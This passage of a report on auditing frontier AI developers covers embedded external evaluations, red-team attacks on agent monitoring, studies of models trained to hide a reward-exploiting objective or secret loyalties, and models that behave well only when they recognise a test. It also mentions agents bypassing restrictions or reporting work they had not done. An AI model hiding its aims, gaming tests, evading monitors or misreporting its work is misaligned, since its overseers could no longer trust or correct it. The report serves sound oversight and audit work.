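| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts, and monitoring records from that run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
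| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a few models, their raw reasoning, and selected tests | Can't publish results on models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its researchers work with OpenAI's, using Goodfire's software | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

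Goodfire's role looks more like a supplier's than an auditor's, as Mowshowitz notes. The ban on publishing results about internal models matters because outsiders have no other way to learn about unreleased models. At a developer like Safe Superintelligence, such a ban would cover everything. Transluce can, however, send its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with formal oversight of the company will read them.

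By early December, the main news from these pilots was Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had limited its access. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI said it was providing models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing. Both statements could be true, since a company can provide many kinds of records about a small part of its work. Apollo had kept the right to describe the limits on its work in public, and without that right nobody outside would know about the dispute. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it an essential part of the agreement.

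GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that embedded assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments may achieve little if their findings don't influence a developer's decisions. An investor can help the findings influence those decisions by making a payment depend on the developer's response to a bad report.

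An investor could copy one of METR's exercises as part of an ordinary deal. In March 2026 METR described how one staff member had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had successfully done the same at OpenAI, also over three weeks. Three weeks of one person's time is about 120 hours, nearly as long as the average venture firm spends on all its due diligence for a deal. Attacking a safeguard also provides better evidence than reading the developer's description of it, because a safeguard that doesn't work is unlikely to withstand a skilled attacker, however the developer describes it.

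### Searching a model for a hidden objective

A developer can follow every procedure and still produce a dangerous model, so a reviewer may want to examine the model as well as the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* uses means, motive and opportunity to sort the evidence on whether AI agents inside a company could start running without anyone's knowledge. A reviewer can measure the agents' means, or ability, with controlled tests, and can assess opportunity by attacking the company's safeguards. Motive is the hardest to assess because people can't simply read a model's objectives from its weights.

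*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could find an objective that had been deliberately trained into a language model. Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second program that scores their answers. The researchers trained a language model on invented documents about 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws, and it went on to exploit others that it had only read about. It had apparently learned the general aim of getting high scores from the reward model, regardless of what the user wanted. Finally, they trained it to hide this aim when asked about it.

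Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing what the experimenters had done. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They searched the data, probed the model's behaviour and used software that picks out concepts inside the network. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the objective.

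The result suggests that access matters, but only four teams took part. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team without the weights. The task was also easier than a real one. The teams knew they were looking for something, and the training data contained documents describing the flaws, which would not exist for an objective that arose by accident.

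Later studies tried to automate the search. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an AI agent solved the same puzzle in 13% of its attempts, and that combining the findings of many parallel attempts raised this to 42%. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An AI investigator did best with tools that only sent messages to the model, although tools for examining its internals sometimes helped. Models that had learned the behaviour from documents were much easier to catch than models that had learned it from examples of the behaviour.

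These experiments give an investor reason to ask for the training data and a copy of the weights on the developer's premises, and to treat a clean result as weak reassurance. Automated investigators often failed to find deliberately planted behaviours, and how often they would miss unintended ones is unknown.

### Models that can tell they are being tested

A model can behave better when it is being tested, as people do when they know an inspector is watching, without having any human-like wish to deceive. Tests tend to look alike, with features such as invented companies, unusually clear temptations and tools that don't quite work, and a model trained on many descriptions of tests may recognise the pattern. Training can also reward good behaviour mainly in situations that resemble tests. Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI demonstrated that awareness of being tested affects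 how models behave.

Outside evaluators may be unable to assess a model that appears to recognise when it is being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety document published with the model in February 2026, describes an example. Apollo tested an early version and found no serious misbehaviour, but the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo decided that it could learn little about the model's real tendencies without many more experiments, so it gave no formal assessment.

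Suppose a safe model behaves well in a certain test 99% of the time, and a model with a harmful objective does so 40% of the time if it can't tell that it is being tested. A reviewer who is 50% confident that a model is safe should become 71% confident after seeing it behave well. Now suppose the harmful model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. It then behaves well 94% of the time overall, and one good result raises the reviewer's confidence from 50% to only 51%. Ten good results would raise it to 63%, even if the tests were independent. A single failure would still lower it from 50% to 14%.

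Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three limits of testing a finished model. The model may be aware that it is being tested, it can do harm inside the company long before its release, and many risks depend as much on the controls around the model as on the model itself. Apollo says that tests of the finished model could not have caught a recent incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

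A reviewer can make tests harder for a model to distinguish from normal use by building them from the developer's real tasks, files and tools. Researchers with access to the model's internals can also try to suppress the activity that seems to represent "this is a test" and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Neither method is certain to work, because nobody can prove that a model has not detected a test.

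The best evidence comes from ordinary use, when there is no test for the model to detect. Staff at a developer use its unreleased models every day, often as agents that write code and run experiments, and the company may keep full records of their actions. A reviewer can randomly sample a few hundred of these sessions and look for agents that bypassed a restriction or reported work they had not done. If 300 sessions showed no misbehaviour, the earlier rule for zero failures would support a rate below 1%, provided that the reviewer would recognise misbehaviour. That could still mean nearly 100 sessions with misbehaviour each week at a developer whose agents run 10,000 sessions a week.
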